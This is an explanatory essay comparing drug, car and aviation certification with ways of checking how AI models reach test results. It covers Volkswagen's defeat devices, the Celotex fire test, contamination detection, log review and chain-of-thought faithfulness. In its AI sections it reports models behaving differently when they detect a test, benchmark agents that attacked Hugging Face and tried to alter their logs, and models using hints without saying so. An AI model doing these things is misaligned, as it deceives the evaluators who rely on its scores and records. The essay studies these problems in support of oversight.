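A treatment designed for one person's mutation can't go through a trial with hundreds of patients. In 2025 doctors gave a baby known as KJ, who had a rare and potentially fatal genetic disorder, the first gene-editing treatment made for a single person. By May 2026 an FDA official was calling the treatment "very successful", according to BioSpace, a trade publication.

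In February 2026 the FDA published non-binding draft guidance on such treatments, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. It covers severely debilitating or life-threatening diseases that affect too few people for a randomised trial, and focuses on gene editing and on treatments that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Arnold & Porter describe the framework's five main elements in detail.

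| What the company has to show | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|
| A specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault causes the disease | Mechanism |
| The treatment targets that fault or something closely connected to it | Mechanism |
| Doctors know well how the disease progresses without treatment | Comparison for judging the outcome |
| The treatment reached its target or made the intended edit | Mechanism |
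| Patients' health or the course of their disease improved | Outcome |

Despite the name, the last element means that a good story about the mechanism is not enough. The legal standard is still substantial evidence, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, and the company needs at least one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence. The investigation may now be the first test of the treatment in people, and it may compare patients with their own earlier condition and with records of untreated patients. The results must be strong enough to exclude chance, and the company must show that neither other treatments nor the disease's natural ups and downs can reasonably explain the improvement. For full approval, a biomarker (a biological measurement) can replace improved health as evidence only if it is already known to predict a benefit. The FDA also expects companies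 to keep collecting safety data after approval.

Evidence about mechanism matters most when a company wants to extend an approved treatment. A gene editor may need a slightly different guide molecule for each mutation in the same gene. According to HHS, the US health department, strong evidence for the mechanism could justify adding versions for patients whose mutations were not in the original trial. This is similar to switching from lemons to limes, except that here scientists know which part they are changing and what it does.

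The legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Steven Joffe support the framework for treatments that only one or a few people need, but warn against extensions that would inappropriately lower the agency's standards. In their comment to the agency, in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they note that FDA leaders have publicly suggested using it for common diseases too, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that companies justify why a randomised trial is infeasible. Their objection seems right, because a company that can run a large trial has little justification for offering a mechanism instead.

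Companies and patient groups mostly have the opposite worry. Some executives told BioSpace that treatments for one person will never pay for themselves, so the framework needs to cover larger groups of patients. Another objection was that academic teams can't afford the manufacturing standards the draft expects before the first patient gets a dose. Patient advocates whose comments appear on the Friends of Cancer Research website find the requirement for a "well-characterized natural history" vague and fear it will exclude many rare diseases, because nobody has tracked enough untreated patients. Ropes & Gray also question whether reviewers will be as flexible as the draft suggests, since the FDA has recently turned down several rare-disease treatments that relied on comparisons with outside records.

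Prasad left the agency at the end of April 2026 and Makary left in May, but work on the framework's central idea continued. In October the FDA issued another draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026). Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (2026) describes it as an approval framework for treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. The FDA also launched a broader rare disease initiative that month, and its *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) indicates that the initiative was still taking shape in November.

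### Why mechanisms matter more in small trials

The case for the framework follows from the rule for updating odds. Suppose 60% of patients improve on a drug if it works, and 30% improve if it doesn't. If two out of three treated patients improve, that result is about 2.3 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Someone who had put the odds at 4 to 1 in the drug's favour, because scientists had found the faulty gene and seen the drug correct it, would now be about 90% confident that it works. Without such evidence, someone who started at 1 to 9 would be only about 20% confident.

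An improvement in 120 out of 200 patients is more than a million billion times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Both people should then be practically certain that it works, provided that the 30% figure is right and the trial was fair. Evidence about the mechanism, which makes a great difference after three patients, makes almost none after 200.

Small trials can provide stronger evidence when the course of the untreated disease is predictable. If only 5% of untreated patients improve, the chance that three out of three would improve without treatment is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The framework therefore requires that the disease's natural history be well known, even though this excludes some patients.

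Relying on a mechanism is still risky, because a small trial can't correct a mistaken belief about how a treatment works. Cardiologists in 1987 had seemingly excellent reasons to trust flecainide. If only three patients had taken it, at the death rate in the heart trial, there would have been a 77% chance that all three survived the ten months. The FDA's plan to collect safety data after approval is therefore an important part of the framework.

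The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose most important task comes up so rarely that testers can observe only a few attempts.

### A drug does not adapt to its trial

The comparison with AI has a serious limit, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently, while a drug cannot. Flecainide affects a damaged heart in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. People can still distort the results. Patients may feel better because they expect to, and companies may choose the patients or measurements most likely to make their product look good. Medicine has remedies for these human influences, such as placebos and a requirement to state in advance what the trial will measure.

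An AI system can perform differently in a test than in ordinary use because its developers trained it on similar tests, or because it detects that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read about the benchmark's scoring and changed their behaviour in response. Clinical trials can blind patients to which treatment they are getting. To blind an AI system in a similar way, testers would have to make the test indistinguishable from real work, which gets harder as systems get better at spotting differences.

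AI is easier to study in another respect, because testers can often run thousands of attempts cheaply on identical copies of a model, while doctors treating KJ had one patient. Many AI tasks therefore don't have the shortage of trials that makes mechanisms so valuable in rare diseases. But more trials won't help if the system always behaves differently in them than it does in use. That gives AI testers a reason, which drug regulators don't have, to study the route.

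## What does engineering certification require beyond a passed test?

Unlike drugs, some engineered products can detect when they are being tested, and manufacturers sometimes alter a product before testing it. Other products must fail so rarely that nobody could test them for long enough to confirm the failure rate. Engineering regulators have therefore spent decades working out what to require besides a good test result.

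### Performance and prescriptive standards

A prescriptive standard specifies a product's design. It might require a fire door to be made of solid oak 44 millimetres thick. A performance standard specifies the result, such as holding back a fire for 30 minutes, and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Performance standards are outcome criteria, and prescriptive standards are a strict kind of mechanism criterion.

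The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that prescribe a design, because companies can meet them however they choose. Under a performance standard, a manufacturer that invents a lighter fire door can sell it as soon as it passes the test, without waiting for the government to change a rule requiring doors to be made of oak.

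The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced prescriptive design requirements with performance-based ones for aeroplanes that seat up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds at take-off. The old rules were based on the aeroplanes of their day, so a company with a new kind of engine or cockpit display often had to negotiate special conditions. Officials expected the new rule to bring safety technology to market sooner and cut costs, according to General Aviation News' *FAA issues final rule overhauling airworthiness standards* (2016). Flying's *FAA Revises Part 23* reports that the agency delayed the start until 30 August 2017 because the changes were so extensive.

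Prescriptive standards remain in use. The FAA's *Part 23 Amdt 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* describes "detailed design standards", which are prescriptive methods for meeting the new safety objectives. In a later notice, the FAA (2025) reviewed standards from ASTM, an industry standards body, as a basis for complying with 65 sections of the rules. It accepted some unchanged and others with added conditions. A company that follows an accepted method doesn't have to prove from scratch that it works, but a company with a new design can argue for a different way of meeting the same objective.

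A rule that states only the required result relies heavily on the test. An inspector can check at any time that a door is made of oak, but has to burn a sample to find out whether it will hold back a fire, and the sample may differ from the doors in the building.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

US limits on car exhaust are performance standards. A manufacturer can use any engine design, as long as the exhaust stays within the limit while the car runs through a set sequence of speeds on laboratory rollers. Volkswagen, with its Audi and Porsche brands, sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected this test and fully turned on the emission controls only during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that in normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the permitted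 level.

The EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* gives the limit for one of the cars, the Jetta, as 0.07 grams per mile. Forty times that limit is 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice what the agency allowed diesel cars in the late 1990s.

The software could recognise the test fairly easily. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) lists the cues it used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Steering wheel position helps identify a test because a car on rollers can run for miles without anyone turning the wheel. In the larger engines, a timer matched the length of the test, and the controls switched to a dirtier mode when it ran out.

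The cars really were clean on the laboratory's rollers, so they would have passed under a rule based only on that result. But US law also bans defeat devices. The regulation defines an "auxiliary" device broadly, as any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use".

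The regulation exempts devices that protect the vehicle from damage or accident, that do only what the engine needs to start, or that serve certain needs of emergency vehicles. It also exempts a device if the official test already substantially includes the conditions in question. That makes sense, because any extra pollution will then show up in the test result.

This ban is a mechanism criterion because it forbids a kind of design. But its definition of that design depends on what the design does outside the test, so regulators can apply it without proving what the programmers intended, or even that the software recognised a test. CAISI's definition of cheating by AI agents has the same advantage.

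Nobody can test a car under every possible driving condition, so testing can miss a defeat device. The regulation therefore requires a company applying for a certificate to list all its auxiliary devices, state what each one senses and controls, and explain why any that weaken the emission controls are not defeat devices. The EPA can demand more technical detail and can refuse the certificate.

A company that fits an illegal switch is unlikely to list it, but the duty to list devices still helps because leaving one off is itself a violation. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over its larger engines in November 2015, the company at first denied that the software was a defeat device but admitted not following the notification procedure. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

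The European Union had a nearly identical definition, but Muncrief and colleagues point out that it had no comparable procedure for disclosure. Volkswagen's representatives told British MPs that the EU rules did not require manufacturers to "declare software" and did not forbid a car from detecting that it was being tested. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, the main way these cars limited nitrogen oxides, was not part of the emission control system. A ban on a mechanism is much weaker if nobody has to disclose the mechanism and no official has a clear duty to ask about it.

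### Testing on the road

The most direct remedy was to widen the outcome test. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A week after the EPA first made its accusation public in September 2015, it announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, and officials declined to tell manufacturers what the extra tests would be. The EU added an official on-road test.

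A road test isn't automatically conclusive. In *Catching Defeat Devices*, Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) drove a Mercedes C200 four times along the same route, following the rules of the EU's on-road test. The car had passed the laboratory test with 15% to spare, but its emissions on the road ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the laboratory limit. The differences were linked partly to the outdoor temperature, so a single drive could have given a misleadingly high or low figure.

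Bernard and colleagues instead vary the conditions and look for a pattern. A car that stays clean outside the test conditions gives little reason for suspicion, and one that is dirty even under test conditions is probably faulty. A car that is clean only under test conditions may have a defeat device. The most suspicious pattern is a rise in emissions outside the test conditions that persists after the testers restore those conditions. If cold air alone had caused the rise, warming the air should have reversed it.

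Even then, the manufacturer may have a legitimate reason, such as protecting the engine, so the last step of the method is to discuss the results with the company, which the regulator can use to decide what to ask. Bernard and colleagues complain that European authorities had generally accepted manufacturers' explanations without question, and report that most, if not all, makers of diesel cars in the EU had used some type of defeat device.

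An examiner who suspects that an AI model behaves better when it detects a test could use the same method, changing one feature of the test at a time to make it more like ordinary use.

### The Celotex fire test

The people who set up a test of building materials can change what goes into it, even though the materials can't detect that they are being tested. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread quickly mainly because the building was clad in aluminium panels with cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns well. Many of the panels covered RS5000, a combustible insulation made by Celotex.

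Official guidance allowed combustible insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall if the complete wall system had passed a large fire test. Testers build the wall on a tall rig, light a fire at the bottom and measure the temperature higher up with thermocouples (electrical thermometers). The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Celotex passed this test.

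Celotex's first test, in February 2014, failed when flames rose over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. For the second, Celotex thickened the outer panels from 8 to 12 millimetres. It also put 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, over the upper thermocouples and at the top of the rig, and covered them with thinner panels to keep the surface nearly even. The wall passed in May. The inquiry called these and other changes "a conscious decision by Celotex to manipulate the design of the rig".

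The test house, BRE, left the boards out of its written description, although a photograph in the draft report showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph and gave a false reason. BRE kept the photograph, but nobody corrected the description. The inquiry found that the BRE technician in charge had known about the boards, though he denied it, and that BRE had gradually become too close to its clients.

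The wall on the rig passed, but Celotex and BRE described it incorrectly, so readers of the report thought a weaker wall had survived the fire. An independent person could have caught the error by comparing the rig with its description, without understanding how the insulation burned. BRE's procedures required staff to compare the rig with the drawings, but Celotex never commissioned drawings that showed the boards, and BRE went ahead without them.

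Even an accurate report would have supported much less than Celotex claimed, because the result applied only to the complete wall tested. Celotex marketed RS5000 as suitable for tall buildings in general. LABC, a body representing local authority building inspectors, issued a certificate that implied the same. Its assessor had drafted the key statement in Celotex's words before BRE's classification report arrived. Yet in 2013 a Celotex product manager had told a colleague that the insulation realistically shouldn't go behind most cladding panels because "in the event of a fire it will burn". The company had estimated a less than 50% chance of passing with aluminium composite panels, the general type used at Grenfell.

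An AI company makes a similar mistake if it tests a model with one harness and then advertises the score as the model's own. Anyone who uses the model with a different harness is relying on a system that the test didn't cover.

Later assessments can also rely on a false description. In 2015 the consultancy Exova used BRE's report to judge four other wall designs, without knowing about the boards, and concluded that three would pass. NHBC, which provides warranties for new homes, didn't know about the boards either, but it doubted that anyone would build a wall like the one in the test.

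BRE's result was withdrawn in January 2018 after Celotex admitted "differences" between the test and its marketing, according to Inside Housing. Building reports that the company has admitted "unacceptable conduct" but insists this did not affect other people's decision to use RS5000 at Grenfell.

### When no test is long enough

An honest, realistic test can still be too short. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the most critical aircraft software, using the example of a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

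If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average time between failures. A failure chance of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means that

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

That is more than a million years. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
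|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also be poor evidence of the true rate, because it might have come unusually early or late.

A tester could instead aim for a long run with no failures. A system with a failure rate of λ per hour has an e^(−λT) chance of running for T hours without failing. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a test long enough to reduce that chance to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ. For the aircraft system, λ is 10⁻¹⁰, so the test would need to last about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours.

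The same rule applies to separate attempts. It takes about 300 tasks in a row without a failure to show that an AI agent fails less than once in a hundred tasks, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. Testers normally fix the faults they find, so they could try to predict reliability from the improvement so far. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

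Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about three in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Asking three copies of an AI model to check one another is probably even less reliable, because all three learned from the same data.

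Testing faster than real time can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't easily run it much faster than real time. If a system got only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of over a million years by Butler and Finelli's formula. Many AI tasks also have long gaps between inputs. A model that reviews one contract a day could be tested on decades' worth of contracts in a short time, but someone would also have to check its answers that quickly.

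### How DO-178C examines software

Since regulators can't measure such low failure rates directly, they examine how companies make the software. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D.

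The company must write down what the software should do, review those requirements, and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For many level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. The company also measures how much of the code its tests run. If tests based on the requirements never run some of the code, the company must explain why that code is there, add the missing requirements or tests, or remove the code. This could expose a hidden mode like Volkswagen's, unless the company had written a requirement for it.

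At level A, the tests must run every line of code and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software should deploy an aircraft's brakes only if the wheels are turning and the throttle is closed. That decision takes three tests: one with both conditions met, one with only the wheels turning, and one with only the throttle closed. A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

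A good process doesn't prove that software has a low failure rate. RTCA accepts this common objection and cautions in its standard against deriving a failure rate from a software level. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to processes too, because an experiment to show that a process reliably produces software with such a low failure rate would also take impossibly long. They conclude that any choice between methods for software this reliable has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

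A careful process can also produce software that does the wrong thing because its requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was working as designed, but the design let it act on a single sensor's reading, and checking the code against its requirements could not fix that flaw.

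The objection shows that process evidence can't replace a measured failure rate, but such evidence can still be useful. Testing can rule out high failure rates, and careful development gives engineers reason to expect fewer faults than testing alone could establish. Airliners' long safety record is some evidence that this combination works, although pilots, backup systems and maintenance also contribute to that record.

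### Extending certification to machine learning

DO-178C doesn't suit machine learning well. Engineers who train a neural network to recognise runways don't write a requirement for each step of the recognition. A single picture may run every line of the network's program, so counting the lines that ran reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on the numbers it learned. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

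The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance". Its March 2024 concept paper asks companies to provide adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and to show that the trained system performs as required, handles new data and is robust. Companies also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that their data is correct and represents those conditions.

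Engineering certification combines evidence about the route with evidence about results. For example, a review of the training data could have exposed the shortcut in the COVID-19 X-ray networks, but testing them on more images from the same sources would have missed it.

EASA allows that such evidence may not always be enough, because engineers may not be able to open the "AI black box" fully. Companies may then have to limit the remaining risk in other ways. The agency also said it would not initially accept machine learning in parts that need the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It would accept systems that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. A regulator that can't get enough evidence can still approve a product for less dangerous work.

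On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthiness that responds to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comment. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third version of its concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA (2026) gave 12 August as the deadline for comments.

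EASA (2026) presented its approach to other countries' aviation authorities that September, when the rules were still proposals. It said that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". But it also suggested that regulators could sometimes accept an AI tool's output without examining how the tool produced it. The tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. If people rely on its output in safety work without such checks, regulators should examine the tool, and more strictly when the risk is greater.

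A computer-checked proof meets the first condition, so nobody needs to certify the model that wrote it. A system that helps a pilot land can't meet it, because the aircraft would land before anyone could fully check the system's output.

### Driverless mileage

Cars are easier to judge by results than airliners, because the standard they have to beat is much lower. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, gives the US rate as about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in roughly three million hours, compared with one failure in 10¹⁰ hours for Butler and Finelli's aircraft system.

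Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure rule to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, so proving safety on the road before selling the cars seemed hopeless.

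Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo had nearly reached that distance, with more than 270 million driverless miles. Its own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This distance is long enough to give good evidence about injury crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

The record is less conclusive about deaths. RAND's figure applies only if there are none, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The crash counts even though Waymo's car did nothing to cause it, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver was blameless. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo has kept updating its software and expanding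 to new places.

A large total can also hide poor performance in rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have appeared in its crash statistics.

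The total may reveal little about such situations. Suppose police hold back traffic at a freeway closure once in every million miles that the cars drive. A record of 270 million miles would then include about 270 such encounters. Even if the cars had handled every one correctly, the zero-failure rule would show only that they fail in less than about 1.1% of these encounters. A failure rate that high when police are directing traffic would worry most regulators, however good the cars' overall record.

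The miles are also spread unevenly across types of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its experience with passengers comes from city streets. California's order let the cars keep operating there, and a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week.

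## Can the route be observed well enough to serve as a criterion?

An examiner applying a mechanism criterion to an AI system usually has to infer the route from indirect evidence. "Levels of AGI" suggested only that better instruments might one day make such a criterion practical. Examiners can now search the system's training data, remove something and test again, read the log of its actions, read the reasoning it writes, or study the computation inside it.

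### Searching the training data

The simplest check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A match is good evidence that the model was trained on the question. But *LastingBench* (2025) points out that such searches are poor at detecting paraphrases. A language model can also search for paraphrases, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI tests fail, describes this as expensive and dependent on the model used.

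Outsiders often can't search the training data, because many companies don't disclose it, so they have to look for traces of it in the model. One method, Min-K% Prob, uses the words in a test question to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words with very low probabilities. If even the least likely words in the question have fairly high probabilities, the question was probably in the training data.

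Contamination leaves faint traces. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that modern models' results on seen and unseen texts can be hard to tell apart. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods. They could at first detect that a model had trained on test questions, but further reinforcement learning on clean questions could hide the evidence. A developer might do this by accident, since reinforcement learning is a normal later stage of training.

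Many benchmarks have one part that developers may train on and another reserved for testing. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that no method could reliably identify which part a model had trained on, so they can't distinguish permitted training from contamination. It concludes that open records of where the training data came from are still the most reliable basis for calling a test result uncontaminated.

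If a detector misses many contaminated models, a negative result is only weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose a method flags 60% of contaminated models and 10% of clean ones, and an examiner initially puts the chance of contamination at 50%. If the method doesn't flag the model, the odds that it is clean rise to only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1, which leaves a 31% chance of contamination.

### Taking something away and testing again

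Even proof that a test problem was in the training data doesn't show that the model used that copy. To find out what a result depends on, an examiner can remove a tool or a piece of information and run the test again. If a model's score on long multiplications falls from 98% to 30% without a calculator, most of its correct answers depended on the calculator. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem works the same way, because a remembered answer will no longer be correct. The main drawback of these checks is that the test has to be run a second time.

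Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) show both the strength and the weakness of this method in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests use different words from the database, so the right query for "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" selects the column "website" from the table "backup". One copy of the model saw a schema, a description of the database that gives the correct names, in every training example. The other never saw one.

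| Training | Test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With schema | With schema | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| With schema | Without schema | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Without schema | Without schema | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Without schema | With schema | 10.4% | 83.6% |

The first model did very badly without the schema, which suggests it had been using it. But the second model also did much worse when it received the schema, although the schema was correct and useful. Presumably prompts in that form were new to it. A lower score after a change may therefore mean only that the conditions were unfamiliar, and this could explain part of the first model's drop too. Swapping an item for a similar one, such as a schema with one name changed, is safer than deleting it.

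### Reading the record of a run

An AI agent's log can show which files it opened, which commands it ran and which web pages it visited. This is often the most direct evidence of its route. If the log shows the agent copying the answer from a hidden file, evaluators can identify the route without a theory of the agent's internal computation.

Logs can be long, so evaluators may have a classifier model read them all and ask people to check the ones it flags. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from August 2025, measured how well a classifier can do a related task. METR chose math problems that a model had failed all ten times it tried, then gave it each problem with a clue to the answer. One clue hid the answer in a record of code changes. If the model now solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. For comparison, METR collected runs in which models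 had solved problems without a clue.

The classifier, OpenAI's o3, received the problem, the model's written reasoning and its answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

How far to trust a flag depends on how common cheating is. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the classifier would probably catch all 10 but would also wrongly flag about 38 of the other 990. About four in five flags would be false, so somebody should read the flagged runs before removing them from the score. If half the runs used a clue, only about 4% of the flags would be false.

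A log also contains only what the software recorded, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their records. Some actions are ambiguous even when they are recorded, since an agent may open a page that contains the answer and then solve the problem without using it.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect what led to the answer. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning also regarded it as a way to interpret the model.

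Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

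*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and a similar test of 12 open-weight models. Among 10,276 answers that had switched to match a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Models acknowledged the hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when it said they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge can also change the score a lot. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about experiments at Redwood Research, reports a result close to Chen's for DeepSeek-R1 when an old model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same reasoning to be much more faithful. Young also judged one set of answers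 in two ways and got overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two rates were 68.3% and 98.9%.

The check is cheap, since one of the two judges cost $48.99 for all 10,276 answers, or about half a cent each. But it requires access to the models' reasoning. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who saw only the answers would usually miss them.

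Even complete access may not show when the model settled on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of internal activity which found that models can settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if still working it out.

The Redwood experiments covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. But the companies behind the newest models release only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out hints mentioned in the full version.

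All 30 models were less likely to mention a hint when the hint was correct, by a median of about 21 percentage points. Sometimes a model may have solved the problem without using the hint on its second attempt. But a gap remained on a stricter measure, which also required the reasoning to rely on the hint, even after the researchers dropped every question that the model had ever answered correctly without help. This makes contamination harder to detect, because leaked answers are usually correct.

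### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still accurately describe part of what happened. They replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

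Models also tried each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor's hint was close to 90%. When the hint was a black square beside an option, or a line of data giving the answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

This is a good defence of written reasoning as a partial account, but it is less help to an examiner who suspects a leak. Even if the account leaves out only the leaked answer, that is what the examiner most needs to know about. The examiner also needs to know whether the model used the leaked answer in the attempt that earned the score, and a mention of it in another attempt doesn't settle that.

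METR's experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning can be trusted when the model needs to write in order to do the work, as a person does long division on paper. Some of the clues in the experiment were so complicated that a model couldn't use them without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, the researchers found only three in which the model plausibly left out both the steps and the fact that it was using a clue.

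A leaked answer such as "B" needs no working, so a model can use it without writing anything down. Yet the classifier caught about 99% of runs with simple clues too. The problems were very hard, so a correct answer with no real derivation probably looked suspicious. The same method would work less well on easy multiple-choice questions, where an honest solution may be only a line long.

### Examining the computation inside

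Researchers with a model's files can read every number in it, but the numbers aren't labeled. Interpretability researchers try to find out what parts of the network represent, then change those parts to see whether the model's answer changes as expected.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features led to an answer, then tested their account by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

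When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human-written text, but had learned to do addition separately.

The team also asked whether Haiku reasoned or remembered the answer when it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas at an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the intermediate step mattered. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

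This kind of work is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, and even then saw only a fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours per question, a 500-question test would take 1,500 hours, and most of the questions might still have no satisfactory explanation. A long agent run would be far harder to explain than a single test question.

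In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower task in more detail, giving four language models short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. To find out which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity during a different problem and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly.

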